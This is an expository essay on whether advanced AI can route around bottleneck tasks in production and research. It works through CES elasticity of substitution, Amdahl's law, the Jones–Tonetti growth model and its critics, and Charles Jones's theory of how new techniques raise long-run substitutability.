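# Whether advanced AI can get around bottleneck tasks by redesigning production and research

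## What a bottleneck task is, and what it means to get around one

A bottleneck task, or weak link, is a step in production or research whose short supply limits total output no matter how plentiful the other steps become. Many economists expect tasks that advanced AI cannot do or speed up to hold back its effect on growth and research for a long time. Others answer that a capable enough AI could redesign the process so that the hard step matters less or disappears. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps' growth forecasts to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

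Economists usually describe production as a set of tasks, or separate steps. In a restaurant these include cooking, serving and washing up. If the owner hires five more cooks but leaves one person at the sink, the kitchen turns out more meals only until the clean plates run out. Cooking and washing up are complements, which means that more of one adds little without more of the other. A gas hob and an electric hob are substitutes, since either will boil the soup. A dishwashing machine substitutes for the person at the sink, but clean plates remain a complement to cooked food whether a person or a machine washes them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their growth model on this pattern, with machines and workers as perfect substitutes within each task and the tasks as complements.

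*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

The economist Pascual Restrepo uses a broader definition, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates. He calls a task a bottleneck if either output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or the output added by one more unit of it grows without limit. The second condition includes tasks that become more and more valuable as everything else expands but put no ceiling on output, whereas the weak-link argument depends on such a ceiling.

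### The CES function and the height of the ceiling

Whether there is a ceiling, and how high it is, depends on how easily the plentiful inputs can make up for the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ: the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. The usual production formula is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which σ is the same at every mix. For two groups of tasks, done in amounts X and Z, output Y is

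Y = [a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight on X. If σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, and a fixed Z puts a ceiling on Y no matter how large X becomes. At σ = 1 or above the ceiling is gone. Part of the literature writes the exponent (σ−1)/σ as ρ or θ, so that σ = 1/(1−ρ), and ρ = −1 is the same thing as σ = 0.5.

The height of the ceiling takes only a few lines to work out. Let v be the share of total cost that goes on X. In a competitive market v equals the first term in the bracket divided by the whole bracket. Now let X become unlimited while Z stays where it was. With σ below 1 the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing and a fraction 1−v of the bracket remains. Output therefore rises by the factor

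(1−v)^(−σ/(1−σ))

which is the result Jones and Tonetti derive on the assumption that nothing else changes. Some values:

| Share of cost that becomes unlimited (v) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.714 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 316 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 100,000 |

The middle column is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much faster a system runs when only part of it speeds up. If a computer does half of a two-hour job instantly, the job still takes an hour. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that the law is equivalent to a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, which is the CES function at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value, 0.3. At that value, if cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, as they suppose, unlimited productivity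 in all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

Once σ is above about 0.7, small differences in it matter a lot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to whether AI progress could accelerate by itself while the stock of hardware stays fixed. With equal weights on thinking work and computing power, a σ of about 0.71, close to one estimate for US manufacturing, caps the speed-up at nearly six times, while a σ of 0.83 caps it at 32 times. Most estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two or so, whereas AI could multiply the supply of thinking work by many powers of ten. Nobody has tested the CES function over anything like that range, so the figures in the right-hand column of the table are less reliable than their precision suggests.

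The formula also assumes that the money and people already working on X stay there, though some could move. In Benjamin Jones's model, a research team can spend a fixed budget wherever it helps most. As machines become extremely productive, nearly the whole budget shifts to the tasks they cannot do. The exponent becomes −1/(1−σ), which raises the ceiling by a further factor of 1/(1−v) but does not remove it. If a third of the budget initially goes to machines and σ is 0.5, unlimited machine productivity multiplies the pace of research by 2.25 instead of 1.5.

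### Amodei's claim and Karnofsky's concession

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the optimistic reply in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asks what would still limit it. He starts from the economists' own point, that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. He names several limits, from the speed of experiments to the law, and accepts that intelligence would be heavily bottlenecked at first. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", even if they never fully dissolve. For instance, biologists might learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or improve the science until trials on people are cheaper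 or less necessary. He treats physical laws as absolute.

This is a claim about a sequence, so a slow start would not count against it. That makes it hard to test without a timetable, and Amodei says the key question is how fast everything happens and in what order. He does give a period of five to ten years for his forecasts. He also expects diminishing returns to extra intelligence, which sets his view apart from the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days. In May 2026 he returned to the subject and cited Amdahl's law, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as adding that "things are flexible". Few people have tried to estimate how flexible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be for AI to develop particular technologies.

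Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays argue that AI could bring an explosive acceleration of science and technology. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers an AI that automates 99% of what research needs but cannot run the experiments, or runs them but cannot get regulatory clearance. He agrees that the missing 1% could plausibly slow progress enough to make growth dramatically lower. His scenario needs "extreme levels of automation", with at most a small and limited set of tasks left to people, and he acknowledges that he has not spelled out how each activity would reach that level.

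If we read his 1% as a share of cost, the bottom row of the table shows how much the bottleneck would limit output. Unlimited supply of everything else would multiply output about sevenfold at σ = 0.3 and a hundredfold at σ = 0.5. Either would be an enormous change, but not an explosion. Karnofsky argues that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to make better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each helping to produce more of the others. This helps only to the extent that the hard-to-automate tasks lie outside that loop, and some, such as getting permits for mines, may lie inside it.

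### Four ways around a task

"Routing around" a bottleneck can mean several things, and the restaurant is enough to separate them.

The owner can buy a dishwashing machine, which automates the task. Every plate still needs washing, but a machine now does it. Jones and Tonetti's model covers this case. Its list of tasks never changes, so tilling the soil is one task whether the farmer uses bare hands, an ox and plough or a GPS-guided tractor. A new procedure counts as higher productivity at the old task.

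Or the owner can serve each meal in one bowl instead of on two plates. The same sink then supports twice as many meals, even though no task has been automated. In the CES function, halving the washing per meal has the same effect as doubling Z, so it doubles the ceiling. Forethought makes a similar argument about AI research, that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Each such saving raises the ceiling only once, so output can keep growing only if there are further savings.

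Paper plates replace washing with a different step, throwing plates away. Washing is no longer the limit, but something else becomes one, perhaps the supply of plates or the size of the bins. The gain depends on how much more can be done before reaching the new limit, and on whether the new step does the job as well. Amodei's example of using cell cultures in place of live animals is a change of this type, as are many of the examples in Eric Drexler's *The Bypass Principle*, an essay on how AI-driven change may go around obstacles instead of overcoming them.

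Finally, the owner can give up plated meals and sell sandwiches. Customers still get lunch, but it's a different product that doesn't need a sink. Something similar could happen in AI research, where the aim is a more capable system rather than any particular kind of experiment. Forethought suggests that developers might get there with better software built around existing models, or by extrapolating from small trials. A shortage of computing power would then stop progress only if it blocked every route. It is hard to judge whether a different product meets the same need, since a hungry office worker may be as happy with a sandwich as with a plate of pasta, but a restaurant critic won't be.

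Doing less of the task, replacing it and changing the product are all forms of redesign, because they alter the process. Automation keeps the process the same and changes who does the work. Evidence about whether a task can be automated therefore doesn't settle whether the process can be redesigned. Proof that no robot can wash a wine glass is a strong objection to automating the washing, but not to switching to paper cups. Similarly, a robot that washes glasses perfectly is not evidence that anyone can redesign a kitchen.

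Finding a way around a bottleneck task would bring a large reward, because scarce tasks are valuable, but the reward doesn't guarantee that a way exists. Coey criticises the Jones–Tonetti model for assuming that new ideas raise productivity across tasks generally, whereas he would expect intense incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks.

### Higher σ, or fewer bottlenecks at the same σ

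Optimists sometimes reply with a general claim that inputs become easier to substitute as AI becomes more capable. This could mean two quite different things.

One is that σ itself rises. Forethought argues that a sudden influx of AI researchers would at first speed up AI progress only modestly, because existing methods need a lot of computing power for each unit of thinking. Once the AI systems had reorganised the work to take advantage of abundant thinking, σ might come close to 1, possibly within days or weeks. The argument relies on an analogy with economic growth, where inputs seem easier to substitute for one another over the long run than from one year to the next. Direct support would require data on how output responds to a change in the mix of inputs, before and after people have had time to adapt, and preferably at several levels of AI capability. Such data are scarce. Whitfill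 and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between computing power and research labour from the records of four AI developers between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

The other possibility is that σ stays constant while the human-only share, the fraction of tasks that AI cannot yet perform, shrinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research this way. However much AI labour is available, the amount of research that a fixed number of people can support has a ceiling proportional to the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1−σ). At the σ of 0.61 that he uses, each halving of the share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The useful evidence here is which tasks AI can complete and how quickly the remainder is shrinking. Tadepalli infers this from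 the growing length of the tasks that AI systems complete and an assumption about how task lengths are distributed.

Raising σ and extending AI's reach to more tasks can lift the ceiling on output by the same amount. Suppose AI supplies without limit the tasks that make up half of all costs, and σ is 0.5, so that the ceiling is twice current output. Raising σ to 0.714 would lift the ceiling to 5.7 times current output, and so would extending AI's reach from 50% to about 82% of costs with σ unchanged. But raising σ to 1 would remove the ceiling even if people still did half the work, whereas with σ at 0.5 some ceiling remains until there are no human-only tasks left.

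These kinds of change are hard to distinguish in economy-wide data. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is greater than σ, the elasticity between tasks, whenever firms can change which tasks they automate. A rise in the measured capital-labour elasticity could therefore come from ordinary automation, with every task as essential as before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that choose what each task and job contains, and total output in the model can still follow a CES function with σ below 1. The paper assumes the low σ, so it shows only that redesign inside firms is compatible with weak links in the whole economy. To find out which kind of change is under way, researchers would need to record, for individual processes, whether the scarce step is still there, who or what performs it, and how much of it each unit of output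 uses.

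## The growth model in which weak links hold

Jones and Tonetti have gone furthest in turning the weak-link argument into a forecast. They estimate how much of past US growth came from automation, fit a growth model to that history and use it to project future growth. In their simulations, AI speeds up growth only slowly for at least the next 50 years, even where machines eventually take over every task. Their critics accept much of the model's structure and mostly dispute how fast the set of tasks that need people will shrink.

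### How automation raises productivity

For each task on the model's fixed list, a firm uses either people or machines, whichever cost less per unit of work. Suppose a person washing dishes at a restaurant earns $30 an hour and washes 100 plates in that time, while a machine that rents for $10 an hour washes 30. The owner gets 3.3 plates per dollar from the person and 3 from the machine, so the person keeps the job. Once an improved machine washes 34 plates an hour for the same rent, the owner switches to it.

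The switch itself brings almost no gain, because it happens just as the two costs become equal. Jones and Tonetti prove that when automation proceeds smoothly, its immediate contribution to productivity growth is zero. The gain comes afterwards, since the person would have washed about as many plates next year as this year, whereas the machine keeps getting better. Their equation for productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra capital and labour account for) is

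g = z + p + s·(m − p)

where p is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, m is the rate at which machines get better at theirs, z covers general improvements such as higher quality, and s is the share of income that goes to capital.

Better machines therefore help only in proportion to s. As machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper, and when σ is below 1, cheaper tasks take up a smaller share of total cost. Unless machines keep taking on new tasks, s shrinks towards zero and further improvement hardly matters.

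### The evidence for a low σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review in which Gechert and colleagues pool many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour and argue for a mean of 0.3. They also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. They treat all of these as upper limits on σ, because the elasticity between capital and labour also reflects further automation. These estimates support a value below 1 fairly well but give less support to 0.3 in particular, since an upper limit of 0.5 is equally compatible with 0.1.

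Their other evidence comes from computers. The share of US business income that went to owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since dropped to 3.0%, even though computers have become far more powerful and widespread. The price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown, as one would expect with σ below 1.

The size of the drop is harder to explain with σ = 0.3 alone. At that value, if computers had kept doing exactly the same tasks, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would have cut their share of income to a fifth. Computing has become cheaper by much more than that since 2000, yet its share fell by less than a third. The income share is consistent with two explanations: computers took on a great many new tasks in those years, which is the model's explanation, or computing replaces other inputs more easily than σ = 0.3 allows.

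There is also evidence from whole industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found in historical US data that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed aggregate productivity growth. If firms could easily do without what the lagging sectors supply, this unevenness should have mattered much less. The essay also quotes an earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which the limit on growth is "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

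### Freezing automation in 1950

To apply their equation to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over at each date. No ready-made series existed, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the literature and writes reports. They had it list essential tasks for each sector, such as 100 for motor vehicles, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

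Combining this with official figures on output and income, the authors conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People's improvement and all the general improvements together come to at most about −0.1% a year. This figure is low partly because it excludes the gains from better education, which the official data credit separately. The authors also think that a graduate today, working without a computer, would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate of 1950.

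They then suppose that machines and people had improved as they actually did, but that machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023, and at least 87% of productivity growth disappears. If machines had instead taken on no new tasks after 1987, productivity growth would have been 57% lower in motor vehicles, 50% lower in both retail and software, and 20% lower in computer manufacturing.

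The 87% depends heavily on the ChatGPT estimates. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the minimum loss from freezing automation falls close to zero. The 87% also varies with σ, from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen since 1950. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results in their January draft. In that draft, the freeze eliminated essentially all productivity growth, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

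### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecast. The economy spends part of its output on producing ideas, which make people and especially machines more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Research uses the same final output as everything else, so automating production also automates research. New ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, which works against this feedback.

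In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

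The authors run each simulation with three endings: machines eventually do every task, they never manage the last 3%, or they approach 100% without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three are indistinguishable for 75 years, after which growth explodes in the first and sinks to 0.5% a year in the second. Using redesign to get around the last few tasks would therefore change almost nothing in that simulation for most of this century. To change the forecast sooner, redesign would have to shrink the whole set of human tasks faster.

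A rough formula in the paper indicates how much faster. Growth explodes if the ratio

(p + x/(1−σ)) / G

rises above 1, where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, p is again the rate at which people improve, which the authors set at 0.5%, and G is the growth of the whole economy at the start, 3% including population growth. With x at 1.7% the ratio is close to 1. With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2. US history therefore lies almost on the boundary, and an automation rate of 1.8% would be enough to cross it. Crossing it does not mean that much happens soon, though. Even at a ratio of 2 the explosion takes about 40 years, because until then people's slow tasks keep holding back the fast ones.

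The figures have changed with each version. Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% in January and at 13% in the March draft described here, which added the computer-industry simulation. In slides from May, Charles Jones gives 15%. Growth in the slides' faster simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, reaches 13% by 2040.

Their σ has also changed. In an early draft, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, σ is 0.5 and unlimited productivity in all cognitive tasks raises GDP by 50%. In the March draft, σ is 0.3 and the gain is 18%. Peter McCluskey, who criticised the model in July on his blog Bayesian Investor, refers to a version with σ = 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's article in a summer 2026 economics journal, reports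 that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%. That figure is also consistent with σ = 0.2, whereas 0.3 would give 35%. Every version predicts a slow acceleration, but none of the individual numbers deserves much confidence.

Growth can be fast even when the ceiling is low. Reaching the 18% gain within ten years would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual US rate for a decade.

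### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti illustrate weak links with an extreme case. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If every task that software now does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by a little under 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. Even at σ = 0.75, the gain would be only 6%.

The arithmetic is right, but the calculation covers only the tasks that software does today, valued at what the software industry earns. It holds everything else constant, including the list of tasks that people do. If unlimited software also allowed machines to handle insurance claims or drive lorries, those gains would come on top of the 2% and would count as further automation in the model. The example is therefore good evidence against the idea that free software by itself would make a country fabulously rich, but it is little help in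 predicting what happens once firms start to rearrange their work around that software.

### No task ever disappears

Jones and Tonetti treat a new procedure only as higher productivity at an existing task. Their model allows for doing less of a step or replacing it with another that serves the same purpose, but not for dropping it altogether. Somebody or something in the model still has to perform every task on the original list, however much procedures improve.

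They kept the list of tasks fixed because, when tasks are complements, each additional one can hold up the rest, so adding tasks could easily reduce output. By the same logic, removing a task must raise output, although they do not draw that conclusion.

Removing a human task would help more than automating it. Either way, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and at σ = 0.3, halving the number of tasks that people do makes the same workforce almost 2.7 times as effective. But automation also spreads the available machines over more tasks, which removing a task does not. As a rough guide to the scale, suppose new ideas let firms drop 1% of people's remaining tasks each year, on top of the 1.7% that machines take over. The ratio from the section before last would rise from about 1 to about 1.5, halfway to the computer-industry case.

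The historical data cannot show directly whether firms have ever dropped tasks at anything like that rate. The study's instructions for the motor industry limited ChatGPT to tasks that carmakers did in 1950 and still do today, so the list excluded any step that engineers had designed out of the process since then.

If firms had dropped many human tasks, the gain should appear in the productivity growth that neither better machines nor automation explains. This remainder is about −0.1% a year, so past redesign of this sort looks small if ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is right. If the true pace was half as fast, the remainder rises to as much as 1.1% a year, out of total productivity growth of 1.2%, and dropped tasks could explain much of that growth.

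Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which firms invent new goods, which can require tasks that did not exist before. This is closer to the example of the restaurant that switches from plated meals to sandwiches. They found that this version was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions, and they left it for future research.

### Coey: innovation aimed at the bottlenecks

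Coey wrote in March about the January figures, before the computer-industry simulation appeared. He finds nothing especially "AI" about the model. A growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. His first objection is that nobody in the model can aim innovation at the bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti could answer that firms already had an incentive to relieve bottlenecks before advanced AI. In their accounting, the tasks that machines take over next have, on average, higher than average labour costs. The 1.7% already includes the effect of whatever firms did to target bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023. The objection would therefore change the forecast only if AI made firms better at relieving bottlenecks. Relieving one bottleneck also leaves the next one as the limit. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has dealt with the vast majority of weak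 links.

Coey suggests that AI could direct research better by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work and search through possible hypotheses more efficiently. This would change two parameters in the model's research equation, which set how much each extra unit of research effort adds and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti hold both constant and take their values from earlier literature. If AI shifts them, a simulation based on the past will predict growth that is too slow, though Coey's evidence for such a shift is so far only a growing number of anecdotes.

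He also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that do tasks alongside people and ordinary machines and whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This changes the model less than it seems to, because machines are already perfect substitutes for people within each task and investment already increases their number. A digital worker is in effect another kind of machine, and it matters only if it is good at the tasks where existing machines are bad. Digital workers that are good at those tasks would move them from people to machines faster, as in the computer-industry simulation, but the bottleneck would remain at any of those tasks they do badly.

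His doubts about perfect substitution within a task are harder to answer. A lawyer or a nurse may do a bottleneck task together with an AI system, so that better AI makes the person more productive at it. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by definition, because they treat a better computer as an improvement only in the tasks that computers do. Their forecast assumes that people improve by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection to be consistent with the low historical estimates. If joint work with AI raised that rate to 2%, the ratio that determines whether growth explodes would rise by half a point.

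Coey grants that it is much easier to suggest such extensions than to build models that include them.

### McCluskey: when people are no longer the weak link

McCluskey disputes the model's inputs rather than its equations. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he discusses, and thinks the model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions. He predicts general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. He argues that σ stops mattering once machines can do everything that growth requires, because human labour is then no longer the weak link.

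He is right within the model. If people must do some tasks, output depends on a workforce that grows slowly. If machines do all of them, the economy can build more machines for whichever task is running short, and σ affects how productive the machines are but doesn't limit their number. This is partly because the model includes capital, labour and ideas but leaves out other inputs that could run short, such as land, minerals and energy. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. McCluskey himself expects weak links after 2030 to be things like energy. σ would matter again for such resources, and how much would depend on how far AI could redesign production to need less of them.

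So the disagreement is about when machines will be able to do general work. McCluskey argues that AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's data are too old to show this change, since some end in 2017 and none go past 2023. He cites measurements by the evaluator METR, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and claims that the trend will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

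Jones sets two historical examples against this. In his May slides he notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, at higher pay, because they do more than read scans. These are fair warnings about forecasts that start from one impressive skill, but both come from a time when engineers built a separate system for each job, and McCluskey argues that this has changed. Evidence on how well skills transfer from office work to physical work would do more to settle the dispute than either man's examples. Jones does think AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

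### A model in which the explosion comes within six years

Economists also disagree with each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

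In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Davidson and colleagues' model, growth explodes once positive feedback is strong enough. Unlike Davidson and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI research cannot advance faster than other fields and then speed them up. The assumption that matters most for bottlenecks is the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on decades of automation by tractors, machine tools and computers, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent AI.

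Suppose AI did 5% of the research tasks in some field other than software with unlimited productivity, while people did the other 95%. At σ = 0.3, research in that field would speed up by only about 2%. An explosion could spread beyond software only if tasks were much easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti suppose, or if AI's share of tasks kept growing quickly. The fastest automation in their historical data was in the computer industry, where machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, people would still be doing almost four-fifths of their present tasks at the end of the six years.

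## How new techniques make inputs easier to substitute over time

Jones and Tonetti hold σ at 0.3 throughout their forecast, but Jones's own earlier work gives a reason to expect it to rise over time. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), Charles Jones argued that capital and labour are hard to swap in the short run because each production method suits a particular mix of the two. When the mix changes permanently, he argued, people look for methods that suit the new one. If the same holds for thinking and laboratory time, AI could raise research output a long way before a shortage of laboratory time stopped further growth.

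### One laboratory, three techniques

A technique is a recipe for production with its own fixed needs for each input. Suppose a laboratory is limited to 100 hours of equipment time a week but has unlimited thinking, measured in units of thought. It knows three techniques for producing the same kind of result.

| Technique | Hours per result | Thought per result | Results from 100 hours | Total thought needed |
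|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0.25 | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| C | 0.05 | 200 | 2,000 | 400,000 |

If A were the only technique, any thought beyond 100 units would be wasted. With B, the laboratory can use up to 4,000 units. It can also combine the two techniques. With 2,000 units of thought, it would produce about 51 results by A and 195 by B. C raises the maximum output to 2,000 results. Beyond that, more thought can't increase output because the laboratory has no other technique to switch to.

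Each technique uses its inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0), so a laboratory can substitute one input for the other only by switching techniques. A laboratory that paid for both inputs would switch from A to B once an hour cost more than 12 times as much as a unit of thought, and from B to C once it cost more than 950 times as much. If we smooth out the two jumps, the techniques together behave as if σ were about 0.95, as long as the laboratory stays between A and C.

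Each additional result takes 13 units of thought between A and B, which rises to almost 250 between B and C. Altogether, 4,000 times as much thinking produces 20 times as many results. That is a poor return if people do the thinking, but it may be a good one if AI makes thinking cheap enough.

### Why the long-run σ might be 1

Jones wanted to explain how US income per person had grown at a fairly steady rate for 125 years while computers and other equipment became much cheaper relative to consumer goods. In standard growth theory, this can continue indefinitely only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is 1, but most estimates were lower. He proposed that these estimates measure σ in the short run and that it rises to 1 in the long run, which would explain the steady growth.

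Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derived the long-run value of exactly 1 from the way people discover techniques. His inputs are capital and labour, but the argument applies equally to H laboratory hours and T units of thought. A technique yields b results per hour and a results per unit of thought, so its output is the smaller of bH and aT.

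Jones assumes that researchers find techniques at random, with a and b drawn from independent Pareto distributions. The chance of exceeding a level x is then proportional to x^(−α) for a and x^(−β) for b. High incomes roughly follow this pattern, so somebody who breaks the income record has about the same chance of beating it by at least 5% however high the record was. For height, that chance falls as the record rises.

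To yield more than y results, a technique needs b above y/H and also a above y/T. Because the two are independent, we can multiply their chances:

(y/H)^(−β) · (y/T)^(−α) = H^β · T^α · y^(−(α+β))

If researchers have found N techniques, the expected number that beat y is N times this, again apart from a constant. The best technique yields roughly the y at which that number falls to one. Solving for it gives

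Y ≈ c · (N · H^β · T^α)^(1/(α+β))

where c is a constant. This is the Cobb–Douglas function, the special case of the CES function in which σ is 1. The exponents on H and T add up to one, and more thought always raises output. Jones's full derivation replaces "roughly" with an exact probability distribution and arrives at the same exponents.

He also ran a simulation in which each technique allowed some substitution, with a σ of 0.5, and firms could combine two techniques at a time. He generated about 500 techniques, picked a level of capital per worker at random, recorded the highest possible output, and repeated this 1,000 times. Output rose with capital to the power 0.325, very close to the one-third that the formula predicted.

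In his simulation, Jones picked capital levels only between the lowest and the highest for which he had generated a technique. His formula no longer applies beyond the last technique. A Pareto distribution has a minimum, so even the technique that uses thought most wastefully needs only a limited amount of it. Once the laboratory has that much thought, output depends only on the best use of hours found so far, and it again has a ceiling if the stock of techniques is fixed.

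The ceiling rises as researchers find more techniques, but only in proportion to N^(1/β), where N is the number of techniques. N would have to grow by a factor of 1000^β before a laboratory already at the end of its menu could use a thousand times as much thought. Jones reports that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically put Pareto parameters between 0.5 and 1.5. If β lies in this range, the factor is between about 32 and 32,000. So a long-run σ of 1 depends on researchers finding new techniques fast enough to keep up with the supply of thought.

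### How much depends on the distribution of ideas

The evidence that ideas follow a Pareto distribution is suggestive at best. Jones cites a study of German and American patents in which a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well, but a lognormal distribution seems to fit the whole range better. Extreme values are rarer in a lognormal distribution, so if techniques followed one, those that save much laboratory time would be harder to find than Jones's formula implies, and σ would be below 1. Patent values are also only indirect evidence, since they measure an invention's worth, not how much of each input it needs.

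Jones does have a theoretical argument, based on Samuel Kortum's result that growth from searching for better ideas can continue at a steady rate only if the best ideas follow a Pareto distribution. But this supports a Pareto distribution for productivity as a whole, and doesn't establish whether the savings in one input are independent of the savings in another.

Independence turns out to be essential. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, kept the Pareto distributions but allowed the two kinds of saving to be related. When both distributions have the same exponent α and each technique is completely rigid, he finds

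σ = 1/(1 + αδ)

where δ measures the relationship. If techniques that save one input tend to save the other too, δ is positive and σ is below 1. With α = 1, a δ of 0.5 gives σ = 0.67 and a δ of 1 gives σ = 0.5. In that case the best techniques are good all round, so a laboratory uses much the same ones whatever its mix of inputs and has to live with their fixed proportions.

If techniques that save one input tend to waste the other, δ is negative and σ is above 1. For example, σ is 2 when δ = −0.5 and α = 1. There are then many ways on the menu to trade one input for the other, but progress eventually stops because every further saving in one input means using the other less efficiently.

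Both patterns are plausible in research. A better theory of a disease could save both laboratory hours and thinking, whereas a detailed simulation replaces laboratory hours with a lot of thinking. Growiec notes that no empirical evidence shows which pattern is more common, and that Jones gives no reason for assuming independence. Jones's work therefore gives good reason to expect σ to be higher in the long run than in the short run, but much weaker reason to expect it to reach 1.

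### What long-run data show

Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, estimated σ between capital and labour from data on US industries, using only movements that take eight years or more. Their preferred estimate is 0.40. As they included shorter movements, the estimate fell by 40% to 70%, to between 0.12 and 0.24.

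This agrees with Jones about the direction of change but not about where it ends. Suppose an input that accounts for half of all costs becomes unlimited. At the short-run elasticities of substitution, output could rise by 10% to 24%. At an elasticity of 0.40, it could rise by 59%, which is much more but still a low limit.

The estimate may miss some of the substitution Jones had in mind. It relies on differences between industries after removing changes common to all of them in a given year, so if a fall in the price of machinery led every industry to adopt new techniques at the same time, the method would not count that as substitution.

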